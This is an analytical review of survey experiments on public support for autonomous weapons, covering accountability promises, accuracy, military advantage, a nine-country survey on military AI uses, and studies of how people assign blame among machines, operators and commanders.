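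Respondents may hardly have noticed the promise of accountability. Kane reports that studies often find 15% to 40% of respondents inattentive, and gives the example of respondents missing a single altered sentence among paragraphs that everyone reads. The situation here was similar, since the promise came after descriptions of a war and a village, two definitions and two percentages. Respondents probably remembered the percentages instead.

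Other respondents may have noticed the promise but not believed it. Officials often promise accountability after civilians die, and a respondent who thinks armies rarely punish their own officers has little reason to believe the same promise in a survey.

A third explanation is that people believed the promise but did not think it favoured the autonomous drone. As the paper summarises it, the promise was about "the strike", whichever drone carried it out. Readers may therefore expect officers to answer for mistakes in piloted strikes as well as autonomous ones. If the promise improved their view of both drones equally, it gave them no new reason to switch to the autonomous one.

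This third explanation is weaker than it first looks, because the equal-risk figures did not favour the autonomous drone either, yet they seem to have raised support for it by correcting the assumption that it was riskier. A promise that officers would certainly be held accountable in either case should have had the same effect on the 57% who thought accountability would be harder with the autonomous drone, but only if they took it to mean that the difficulty had gone. They could reasonably have taken it to mean that the army would try to hold someone accountable, but would still find this easier when there was a pilot to question.

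The check has the same weakness. Respondents compared the two drones, so it could not detect whether the promise raised their expectations of both equally. Their answers may have stayed the same because they ignored the promise, disbelieved it, or accepted it for both drones. The answers do show that the promise did not noticeably narrow the gap in expectations that was supposed to put people off the autonomous drone.

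People may also have assumed most of what the promise told them. Kane calls such respondents "pre-treated" because they already have the information the experiment gives them. *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, offers some support for this. Americans read about a military strike that killed civilians, with weapons of varying autonomy. The more autonomous the weapon, the less they approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. But they blamed the commanders and operators just as much, whatever the weapon. If people already hold the commander responsible, they learn little from a sentence saying that officers are responsible.

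That finding and the 57% can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because a person can blame the commander fully and still expect him to be easier to defend in court if a computer chose the target. The promise concerned what would happen to the commander, not how much blame he deserved, so pre-treatment explains the null result only for people who had already assumed that he would face consequences.

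Finally, the promise may have reassured some people and alarmed others. It mentions "the unlawful killing of civilians", and a reader might wonder why the army brought that up. Kane suggests looking for opposing effects by checking whether answers are more spread out among people who received the treatment. That doesn't work for a choice between two drones, because the spread of a yes-or-no answer depends entirely on the percentage who say yes. The forced choice also hides any change too small to make someone switch. A woman who strongly prefers the pilot, and only mildly prefers the pilot after reading the promise, is counted the same way in both cases.

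Accountability is probably not a major reason why Americans prefer the pilot. The main evidence is that people's beliefs about accountability did not predict their choices and that people seldom mentioned responsibility. The promise experiment is weaker evidence. It shows that a brief, general assurance, of the kind officials usually give, persuades few people, but it does not show what a promise would do if it convinced people that someone would be held accountable for the machine's mistakes as surely as for a pilot's.

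### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

A better test would begin with the story in which the autonomous drone is modestly more accurate. About 38% of people still chose the pilot there, and those who believed the figures did so for some reason other than accuracy. Because opinion is more evenly divided, there are also more people whom a new argument might tip. If a promise multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by 1.5, an experiment would need about 430 people per group to have 80% power, compared with about 700 where the starting level is 14%. (This assumes that the promise would shift the odds equally in both stories.)

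Respondents would then read one of five versions:

1. no statement about accountability;
2. the original promise about "the strike";
3. a promise that if the autonomous drone unlawfully kills civilians, the commander who launched it will face the same charges as a pilot would;
4. the same promise with something behind it, such as an independent prosecutor and earlier convictions;
5. a warning that, according to military lawyers, nobody could be prosecuted for what the autonomous drone did.

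After choosing between two drones, people would say how likely it was, for each drone, that someone would be punished for unlawful deaths. They would also rate how strongly they preferred one drone to the other, so that the study could detect smaller changes in preference. Half could answer the punishment questions before choosing, to test whether merely raising the subject affects the choice.

| Explanation | What people would expect to happen | Which drone they would choose |
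|---|---|---|
| Accountability does not matter to them | Versions 3, 4 and 5 change their expectations | Much the same in all five versions |
| They did not believe the promise | Versions 2 and 3 change little, version 4 changes a lot | Support rises only with version 4 |
| The promise favoured neither drone | Version 2 raises expectations for both drones, version 3 closes the gap between them | Support rises with version 3 but not with version 2 |
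| They already assumed that officers would answer | Versions 2, 3 and 4 change little, version 5 lowers expectations | Support falls with version 5 |

The warning in version 5 is the most useful addition because it removes accountability, whereas every version of the promise tries to add it. People who already take accountability for granted can show that they value it only when it is taken away. The results would probably be less clear-cut than those in the table, since different people may have ignored the original promise for different reasons. With five groups of 430, the experiment would need about 2,150 respondents, roughly twice as many as in either of Rosendorf and colleagues' larger surveys.

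Measuring the effect of the word "unlawful" would need a separate test. The original promise leaves out honest mistakes, which are the risk described in the story and which worried most respondents who explained their choice. Another group could read that officers will face consequences for any civilian whom the drone mistakes for an insurgent. That promise might reassure far more people, but it would commit the army to punishing officers who had done nothing wrong.

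## What else changes support for autonomous weapons?

In the 2022 American experiment, a modest advantage in accuracy changed support far more than the promise to hold officers accountable did. Military advantage and whether a human makes the decision to kill probably also matter more than the promise, though much of the evidence for this comes from surveys that did not randomly assign people to read different texts. The type of enemy seems to matter little.

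### Military advantage

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, adapted a question from Carpenter's 2013 poll. Among Americans who answered it with no added context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not more effective. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more useful. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offend the "public conscience" that the Martens clause protects.

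Political scientists who know the study describe the size of the effect differently. *Algorithmic Aversion* describes opposition as weakening "substantially" when the weapons offer greater military utility. Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, calls the respondents "somewhat less averse" and notes that 50% stayed opposed after reading the favourable arguments. Her figure is puzzling because it is no lower than the 48% in the group that read no arguments. It may combine versions of the text that changed opinions with versions that didn't, or the favourable arguments may have persuaded people who were unsure but not those who were opposed.

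Carpenter objected mainly that Horowitz had tested arguments for the weapons but none against them. Her own respondents had volunteered plenty of drawbacks he could have tested, such as civilian deaths, malfunctions and a greater likelihood of war. She also thought that leading questions can get people to say almost anything, whatever they believe. In her view, the experiment therefore measured when people will set their conscience aside, not what their conscience tells them. She compared it to asking about torture in a ticking-bomb scenario. Some people do become more willing to accept torture when asked this way, but most Americans still opposed it throughout the Bush years.

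Horowitz replied on the same blog that he had left out the drawbacks because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed autonomous weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. If people had still rejected the weapons after reading that they worked better and saved American lives, that would have been unusually strong evidence of a moral barrier. He agreed that describing the weapons as performing worse would probably have increased opposition, and thought this was worth testing. He added that a plain question also has problems, since someone who dislikes all weapons will say she opposes autonomous ones.

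In a longer reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz questions the line Carpenter draws between conscience and calculation. He argues that a person can reach a moral conclusion by weighing costs and benefits, unless morality forbids judging acts by their consequences. Carpenter had already accepted that some supporters have a moral reason, because they believe autonomous weapons would protect civilians better than soldiers can. She answered in the comments that she objected to drawing conclusions about the Martens clause from a survey experiment that asked people to think only about military necessity, not to survey experiments in general.

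Both have a point, but a question without context is less neutral than Carpenter suggests. Rosendorf and colleagues found that Americans who read no figures tend to assume that the autonomous drone is the less accurate of the two. A plain question therefore tends to measure what people think of an inaccurate weapon. Some would change their minds if they learned that it was accurate, without giving up any moral belief. But Horowitz asked people to take the weapons' advantages as given, and a real government would have to convince a sceptical public of them. His results are a better guide to what successful persuasion could achieve than to what people now think.

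The accountability promise was itself a favourable argument of the kind Carpenter objects to. If researchers could use such arguments to bring respondents to almost any view, the promise should have raised support noticeably, but it did not. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest rise, but its result suggests that people accept some reassurances and not others.

Another kind of military argument is competition with other countries. The Gallup survey found that Americans are more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries do so first. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel revisited the question with 2,500 Americans in *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), because people are now more familiar with AI and the world has become less predictable. According to Jungherr and colleagues, this work links a sense of competition and adversaries' behaviour to greater support for the weapons.

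### Accuracy and the enemy

Most experiments have used American respondents, and many have used terrorists as the enemy. The 2022 experiment did both. People may approve of almost any weapon if the target is a jihadist camp, so the results might not carry over to a war between states. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

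Rosendorf and colleagues report that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others. The similar response to risk makes it less likely that the large effect of accuracy in 2022 was peculiar to Americans. The lack of a significant effect from the enemy's identity also removes one reason to dismiss the 2022 findings, although the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers did not vary accountability in this study, so the American experiment remains their only test of the promise of accountability.

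An earlier Japanese study, *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023), also suggests that civilian deaths affect support. It analysed answers from 445 people surveyed in June 2022, who imagined leading a country at war. Sending soldiers into a city would cause casualties among 10 of their own troops, 100 enemy troops and 100 enemy civilians. Using autonomous weapons would cause 100 casualties, all on the enemy's side. About 49% chose the weapons, 24% refused and 27% found it difficult to decide.

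Of the people who thought the weapons would reduce civilian casualties, 78% would use them, compared with 41% of those who expected an increase. Arai and Matsumoto randomised only the order of the stories and questions, although they call their study a randomised controlled experiment. They did not assign people to expect more or fewer casualties, so people's opinion of the weapons may have caused their expectation instead of resulting from it. The story ruled out an increase by capping total enemy casualties at 100, yet 37% of respondents expected one. They may have misread the story, or distrusted the weapons too much to believe it.

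In the study, the 107 people who refused to use the weapons had to choose a single reason. Human dignity came first, with 51 people, while 31 (29% of the refusers and 7% of the whole sample) chose the reason that machines cannot be held responsible for accidental shootings. Only 13 chose technical failure. Accountability looks much less common here than in the Ipsos polls, where opponents could choose several reasons and 53% chose it.

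Odds ratios make it easier to compare changes that began from different levels of support.

| What changed | Support | Odds ratio | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers "will be held accountable" (*Algorithmic Aversion*) | 14% to 16% | 1.2 | Yes |
| The autonomous drone is modestly more accurate than the piloted one (*Algorithmic Aversion*) | 14% to 62% | 10.2 | Yes |
| Other countries develop the weapons first (Gallup) | 39% to 53% | 1.8 | No |
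| Respondents' own country is defending itself (Arai and Matsumoto) | 49% to 58% | 1.5 | No |

The last two ratios are calculated from the percentages and count undecided respondents as not supporting the weapons. The comparison is rough because the questions also differed. Gallup asked about developing weapons, the Japanese respondents decided whether to use them, and the Americans in the 2022 experiment chose between two drones. Choosing between drones may make the effect of accuracy look especially large, since anyone who cares about civilians has an obvious reason to pick the safer one. But the gap between 1.2 and 10.2 comes from a single experiment with the same story and the same question, so differences between surveys can't explain it.

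Support depends on more than accuracy, since a third of the Americans preferred the pilot even when he was the greater danger to civilians. People make similar choices about other weapons. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) showed 1,046 Americans military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties had the largest influence on support, but the type of weapon also mattered. People liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional munitions, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they liked to a less deadly one with a weapon they disliked. The study did not include autonomous weapons, so their place in this ranking is unknown. A study of the same design could include them and also vary accountability, to measure how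 many more civilian deaths people would accept in order to have an officer who could be punished.

### Which military uses of AI people accept

A person can accept AI in the armed forces and still object to a machine that kills without human approval. Jungherr and colleagues measured these attitudes separately by asking 9,000 people to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

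| Use of AI | Average of nine countries | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
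| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

The first column is a simple average of the country figures. Support drops most at the last step, when the AI goes from suggesting attacks to carrying them out. Letting AI control drones that only jam radios barely reduces support, so people seem to object more to the combination of autonomy and killing than to autonomy itself.

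The last step lowers support by an average of 0.42 points, which is less than the campaign against "killer robots" might suggest. This is about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) or, by a standard conversion, like dividing the odds of support by about 1.6. Average support for the fully autonomous system falls below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. But an average just above the middle does not mean that most people are in favour, and between a tenth and a third of the respondents in each country did not rate this item.

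The wording may also have softened people's reactions. The AI in the last item runs a "defence system" and destroys "enemy units", which respondents could picture as tanks or missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. The wording may also explain why Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but then rated a system that destroys the enemy "without human intervention" at 4.31. Some may have thought that a person who switches on a defence system is controlling it, while others may have agreed with the principle without applying it.

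### Who supports military AI

In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the best predictor of support was how much people thought AI would help the economy, governments, political parties and humanity in general. For each additional point on the seven-point scale of these benefits, support for the six military uses was 0.45 points higher on average. For each point on a scale of hawkishness, which measures willingness to use military force, it was 0.17 points higher. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, education and the other attitudes in the survey.

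Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted people's ratings of the six uses taken together (−0.01 per point). This makes sense, because a person who thinks that machines must not kill has no reason to object to AI that reads satellite photographs. People with stronger principled objections rated the fully autonomous system lower, but the association with the general benefits people expected from AI was about four times as strong. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion more than fear of killer robots does. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it, because it measured what people expect AI to do for society and not their experience of using it.

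People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it, or that people who think AI is powerful see both its benefits and its dangers. Some people may also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would create positive associations among the answers and could partly hide negative ones, such as the effect of principled opposition. The survey company removed people who gave the same answer to everything, but people with a milder tendency to choose high numbers could have remained.

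Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so knowing someone's country or its alliances probably helps little in predicting their view. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of five of the six uses, and Taiwanese respondents were the most supportive of the sixth, the fully autonomous system. These results broadly agree with *Mind over Metal*, although people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more tended to be more supportive.

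### Deciding beforehand or punishing afterwards

The nine-country survey suggests that people may care more about having a human make the decision to kill than about being able to punish someone afterwards. The statement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control scored above 6 in the United States and all six European countries, 5.71 in Taiwan and 5.49 in China. Support was lowest for the one use in which AI kills without anyone's approval. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, promising punishment barely changed people's choices.

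But the survey cannot show that people rank the two in this order, because it had no question about punishing anyone. A respondent who gave human control a 7 might also have given punishment a 7. The six uses also differ in more than the human's role. Someone may rate the last one lower because it describes killing as it happens, while the others describe maps, routes and suggestions, or because it makes them think of a malfunction. And since everyone rated the same six items, the researchers could not compare similar groups who had read about the same attack with and without a human decision.

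The wish for human control also overlaps with the wish for accountability. Jungherr and colleagues describe meaningful human control as including a person who can understand the system, monitor it, intervene and "be held responsible for the outcome". People who insist that an officer approve each strike may want the officer's judgement, which could save civilians. They may also want someone to put on trial if civilians die. They would answer a question about human control the same way in either case.

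An experiment could separate these reasons by varying human approval and legal liability independently. Some respondents would read that an officer approves each target, and others that the drone selects its own. Within each group, half would read that the officer in charge can be prosecuted for unlawful deaths, and half that he has legal immunity. The description has to mention immunity because people would otherwise assume that anyone who approves a strike can be punished for it. If support were much higher when the officer approves targets but has immunity than when the drone selects them and the officer can be prosecuted, people would care more about having a human make the decision. If approval raised support only when the officer could be prosecuted, they would mainly want someone to answer for the result.

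### Opponents who might change their minds

Averages also hide the difference between opponents who would accept a better machine and those who would not. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of a person's attitude depends on whether she holds it as a moral conviction and whether she is concerned with what the weapons are or with what they do. They tested the four resulting kinds of reasoning in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

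Moral opposition to autonomous weapons can rest on different convictions. Someone who is convinced that no machine may take a human life objects to the weapon itself, so better technology will not change their mind, and they might want a ban. Someone else may be just as convinced that armies must spare civilians, and oppose the weapons because they expect them to kill more civilians. If the weapons turned out to kill fewer, that conviction would become a reason to support them, and this person might one day demand that their army use them.

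People without a strong moral conviction can also care about either thing. A taxpayer may oppose the weapons because he doubts they will work, and support them after a successful war. Someone else may feel uneasy about any machine that acts by itself, without thinking it wrong, and get used to the idea as such machines become familiar. (These are illustrations of the four combinations, not cases from the survey.)

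*Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) presented an earlier version of this scheme, which combined morality with beliefs about effectiveness to produce four types: "operational outcome", "moral outcome", "moral instinct" and "technology skeptics". The 2026 version makes better sense of the dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz. Carpenter treated a change of mind about useful weapons as a sign that practical interests had overridden conscience. That may be true of people who change their minds to save their own side's equipment, but not of people who do so because the weapon spares civilians, since they are acting on the same moral concern they had before.

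*Algorithmic Aversion* points out that a worry about responsibility may or may not depend on circumstances. Some people may want strict liability, under which someone is liable for the harm even if he was not at fault. They could accept autonomous weapons if the army named an officer in advance and reliably held him liable. Others may want whoever is punished for the deaths to deserve it. A promise to punish the commander will not satisfy them if they think he neither chose the victims nor could have known that the drone would choose them.

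## Whom do people blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly?

A promise to punish officers can only satisfy people who blame them. In experiments, people tend to blame the commander, and in one they held him more responsible for sending an AI than a human pilot who committed the same crime. But they also put some of the blame on the machine, which no court can punish. In some studies the operator gets less blame as the machine does more, while in others the amount stays the same.

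### The retribution gap

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher argued that robots will cause harm for which people want to punish someone although nobody deserves it. He called this mismatch the retribution gap. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out a slightly adapted version of his argument:

1. A self-learning, autonomous machine cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
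2. In some situations, no programmer, user or owner deserves the blame for it either.
3. So such a machine can do harm for which nobody deserves blame.
4. People are retributivists. When an agent causes harm, they want to find somebody morally responsible and punish them.
5. So people will sometimes look for a culprit where there is none.

The first three steps restate the responsibility gap, and no survey can settle them, because they concern who deserves blame. The fourth is a claim about psychology. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, in proportion to their guilt, whether or not the punishment deters anyone. Danaher thinks most people reason this way by nature. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off, and others in which the punishment people choose depends on how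 blameworthy the offender is.

In a 2023 draft of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen object that the evidence is more mixed than this. Psychologists such as Fiery Cushman have produced many results suggesting that punishment serves social purposes. If the villagers' relatives want revenge, only punishing a guilty person will satisfy them, but if they mainly want to prevent more such deaths, they might accept the army scrapping the weapon.

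A strict retributivist could also deny that there is a gap, because nobody escapes deserved punishment if nobody deserves it. Danaher accepts this, but he is concerned with what people do when they want a culprit and there is nobody the law can rightly punish. Compensation is an easier problem, since a state can make manufacturers pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund, though neither would give the families someone to blame.

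He draws two main dangers from the gap. One is scapegoating, which Kneer and Christen divide into honest error and manipulation. People may wrongly condemn an engineer who took every precaution, or may blame the machine and let off an officer who was careless. A manufacturer or an army could also encourage the second mistake on purpose. The other danger is that people lose trust in the law. If courts keep finding nobody guilty when the public is sure that somebody must be, some people may decide to take revenge themselves. (Danaher also expects the gap to give an opening to those who want to abandon retributive punishment altogether. Whether that is a danger or an opportunity depends on one's view of punishment.)

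*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) mentions a possible real case of frustrated retribution. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. The attackers may instead have been trying to drive dangerous cars off the streets, which requires no wish to punish anybody.

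### General Smith and his two pilots

Danaher was thinking mostly of everyday robots. Kneer and Christen tested his psychological premise in a wartime scenario by turning Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory during a war. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing all of them. Some respondents read that the pilot was Woods, "an experienced human pilot", and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

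Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online and kept 307, after removing those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Of these, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Each answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 7. They first rated how morally wrong the bombing was, then how far the pilot and General Smith were each causally and morally responsible for the deaths. The researchers asked about causal responsibility separately partly to keep people from confusing it with moral responsibility.

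Respondents judged the bombing about equally wrong whoever carried it out, but they differed over who was responsible. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The averages come from the 2023 draft.

| Moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany | Average |
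|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot rated lower than human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Commander rated higher for sending the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Difference in the average for pilot and commander together (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Suppose we pick at random one person who read about EMEX2 and one who read about Woods. If the ratings followed a bell curve, with a *d* of 0.65 the first person would give General Smith the higher rating about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

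Respondents blamed EMEX2 less than Woods, but its average blame rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall, in the United States and in Germany. In Japan, the average was too close to the midpoint to tell whether it was above or below. These respondents were willing to blame a robot, at least when asked for a numerical rating, although Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible one.

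Americans and Germans rated the general near the middle of the scale when he had sent Woods and clearly above it when he had sent EMEX2. The Japanese respondents held him responsible in both versions.

### Does the machine shield the commander?

Kneer and Christen write that people tend to "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system instead of another human. General Smith's results contradict this, because his blame ratings rose in all three countries when an AI replaced Woods, the human pilot. The results do support the narrower claim that the most-blamed human gets less blame when the pilot is a machine. People blamed Smith less for sending the AI than they blamed Woods for dropping the bomb himself. But this compares two men who did different things, and people blamed Smith more for sending the AI than for sending Woods.

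An officer who cared only about his own reputation would therefore send Woods, but an army that wanted to protect its people as a group might prefer EMEX2. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit the pattern, that respondents gave Woods a 6 and his general a 4, and gave EMEX2 a 4.7 and its general a 5.3. Both pairs average 5, but the second includes only one person. The ratings are not shares of a fixed total and shouldn't be added up, but a good part of the blame has clearly gone to a machine, which cannot stand trial.

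Kneer and Christen treat the similar averages as support for Danaher, since people seem to want to blame somebody just as much when a machine did the killing. That is broadly right, but while the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.5 between the pairs, it would more likely than not have missed a difference of 0.2. The respondents also rated moral responsibility, not how much they wanted anyone to suffer, and a person can hold the general responsible without wanting him in prison.

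It is unclear why anyone blames the machine. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may credit it with malice or recklessness, or may treat it as if it had intentions because that makes its behavior easy to understand. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) provides evidence on this from descriptions of accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings. The descriptions were identical, except that some respondents read about an "autonomous robot" and others about a "machine". Calling the machine an "autonomous robot" raised blame by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. It also raised people's estimate of the machine's agency, such as its ability to plan or control itself, and this seemed to account for much of the extra blame. Respondents rated its capacity for emotion and sensation close to zero in both versions.

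So people will blame a machine that they believe cannot suffer. If they want retribution, as Danaher thinks they do, they can't get it by blaming the machine.

### The person at the controls

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, report three survey experiments on a representative American sample. They varied how the work was divided between human and machine, and asked how much the drone's operator was to blame when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy rose. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed, so beliefs about how prone the machine was to error are unlikely to explain the drop in blame.

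This fits with the extra blame on General Smith if people blame whoever made the choices that led to the deaths. The operator's job resembles Woods's more than the general's. With a remote-controlled drone, the operator finds the target and fires. Each step towards autonomy removes some of that work, until he only launches the weapon. The general never aimed at anyone in either version of the story. He decided whom or what to send, and with EMEX2 he made the additional choice to send a machine that makes its own decisions.

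The kind of death may also affect whom people blame. Woods commits a war crime on his own initiative, and a subordinate's deliberate crime partly excuses his superior. Zwald and colleagues described a mistake, which is closer to the danger in the story about the Nigerian village. Nobody in that situation has done anything wicked enough to draw blame away from the others.

Other research finds that blame shifts less with autonomy. In the 2022 paper *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, blame on commanders and operators did not change with the weapon's autonomy. A University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, similarly concludes that people tend to blame the humans involved at every level of autonomy.

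Dawtry and Callan also ran a military experiment, in which 282 people read a story about a raid on a terrorist's compound. An officer orders a technical operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot in the raid. The robot fires its machine gun, in circumstances that the story leaves unclear. The soldiers find two dead men and a wounded civilian girl, who later dies. Half of the respondents had read that the robot was highly sophisticated, with advanced senses and less human oversight, and the other half had read that it was more basic.

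On the seven-point scale, blame on the robot rose from 2.95 for the basic model to 3.53 for the sophisticated one. Blame on the officer was almost the same in both versions (5.03 and 5.02). Blame on the operator fell from 4.90 to 4.73. Zwald and colleagues found a change in the same direction, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

| Study | What differed between the versions | Machine | Operator | Commander |
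|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Christen | AI pilot instead of a human one | Less responsible than the human pilot | Not in the story | More responsible |
| Zwald and colleagues | Degree of machine autonomy | No result reported | Less blame | No result reported |
| *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* | Degree of machine autonomy | No result reported | No change | No change |
| Dawtry and Callan | Sophistication of the robot | More blame | No significant change | No change |

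Dawtry and Callan's result is easy to reconcile with the others. Both of their robots fired without anyone pulling a trigger, so greater autonomy took little control from the operator, and the officer sent a robot in both cases. The 2022 paper's result is harder to reconcile because the paper varied autonomy widely. Respondents may have had different ideas of what an operator does, or may have thought that anyone who takes part in a strike shares the blame. The evidence that blame on the commander rises comes from a single experiment so far, and it would be rash to base policy on it.

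In Dawtry and Callan's study, participants blamed the robot more without blaming the humans less, so people do not seem to divide up a fixed amount of blame. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found something closer to a fixed amount in three studies with 628 people. In their stories about driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever had broken a rule, and in the third study more blame for one meant less for the other.

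A likely reason for the difference is supervision. A driver in a collision is partly excused if the other driver was at fault, but an officer supervises the robot, so if it shoots a girl, the officer has to answer for its bad behaviour too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) offers a little support for this. In its air-traffic game, people took more of the blame for a failed mission when their AI partner looked human and ranked below them. But only 31 people played, and no lives were at stake.

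### Acting under orders

Killing on a superior's orders is different from what Woods did. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to fire a missile at terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Commanders and legal advisers have approved the strike. Depending on which version a respondent reads, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then decides whether to launch or cancel.

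In the first of three studies, with 720 people, participants blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike (*d* = 0.28) and slightly less for launching it (*d* = 0.16). The second study, with only an AI and a pilot, found the same pattern. Yet people did not think that the pilot and the machines had different duties. When Malle and colleagues asked beforehand what each should do, between 80% and 83% wanted the strike to go ahead, whichever one was deciding.

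One proposed explanation is that people accept different justifications from humans and machines. A human pilot belongs to a hierarchy, so he does what his superiors approved if he launches a strike and defies them if he cancels it. People are less inclined to see a machine as a subordinate, so they don't excuse it for launching under orders or blame it more for cancelling against them.

The third study tested this by changing how independent the pilot and the drone seemed. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame he got for cancelling fell from over 20 points on a 100-point scale to 8.5, though this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). When the story mostly stopped calling the drone "autonomous", the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. Both results fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it.

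If the explanation is right, it helps to show why people blamed Woods more than they blamed EMEX2. He killed prisoners without orders, so he had no such excuse. A pilot who fires a missile that his superiors have approved gets slightly less blame than a machine would. The blame he avoids may go to his superiors, but Malle and colleagues did not ask about them.

In the first study, Malle and colleagues also excluded respondents who objected that an AI or a drone cannot be a moral agent at all. A typical comment was that it is "merely programmed". These respondents made up 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. In a later summary of this research, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) accordingly write that "many people", not all, are inclined to judge machines morally.

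Kneer and Christen kept such people in, which makes the high ratings for EMEX2 more striking. If half of their respondents had given it a 1, its average could not have passed the midpoint of 4 even if everyone else had given it a 7. Outright refusal must have been less common, perhaps because the story describes EMEX2 as a mind that makes decisions. Today's autonomous weapons are mostly missiles and drones. People may be much less willing to blame a Harpy, so they could put more of the blame on the officers who launch it, or more of them could think that nobody is to blame.

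### Escaping punishment by delegating

In an experiment with 149 participants at a German university, Feier and colleagues had people punish each other with real money instead of just rating blame. Each participant tried to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a stand-in's would count. The stand-in was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm's error rate matched that of the people in the room. One answer, picked at random, decided whether a third person earned a bonus. That person could raise or cut the chooser's payment by up to €4, and could make the amount depend on whether the chooser had delegated and whether the answer was right.

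After a wrong answer, people in the algorithm group received an average of €0.85 if they had relied on their own work and €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). In the other group, delegating to a person made almost no difference, with averages of €0.73 and €0.83. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

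The evidence for that comparison is weak. One difference is significant and the other is not, but this does not mean that the two differ significantly from each other. A calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the gap between €1.30 for delegating to a machine and €0.83 for delegating to a person, and about the same for the gap between the two benefits of delegating. All these averages are also rewards, so the "punishment" was a smaller tip.

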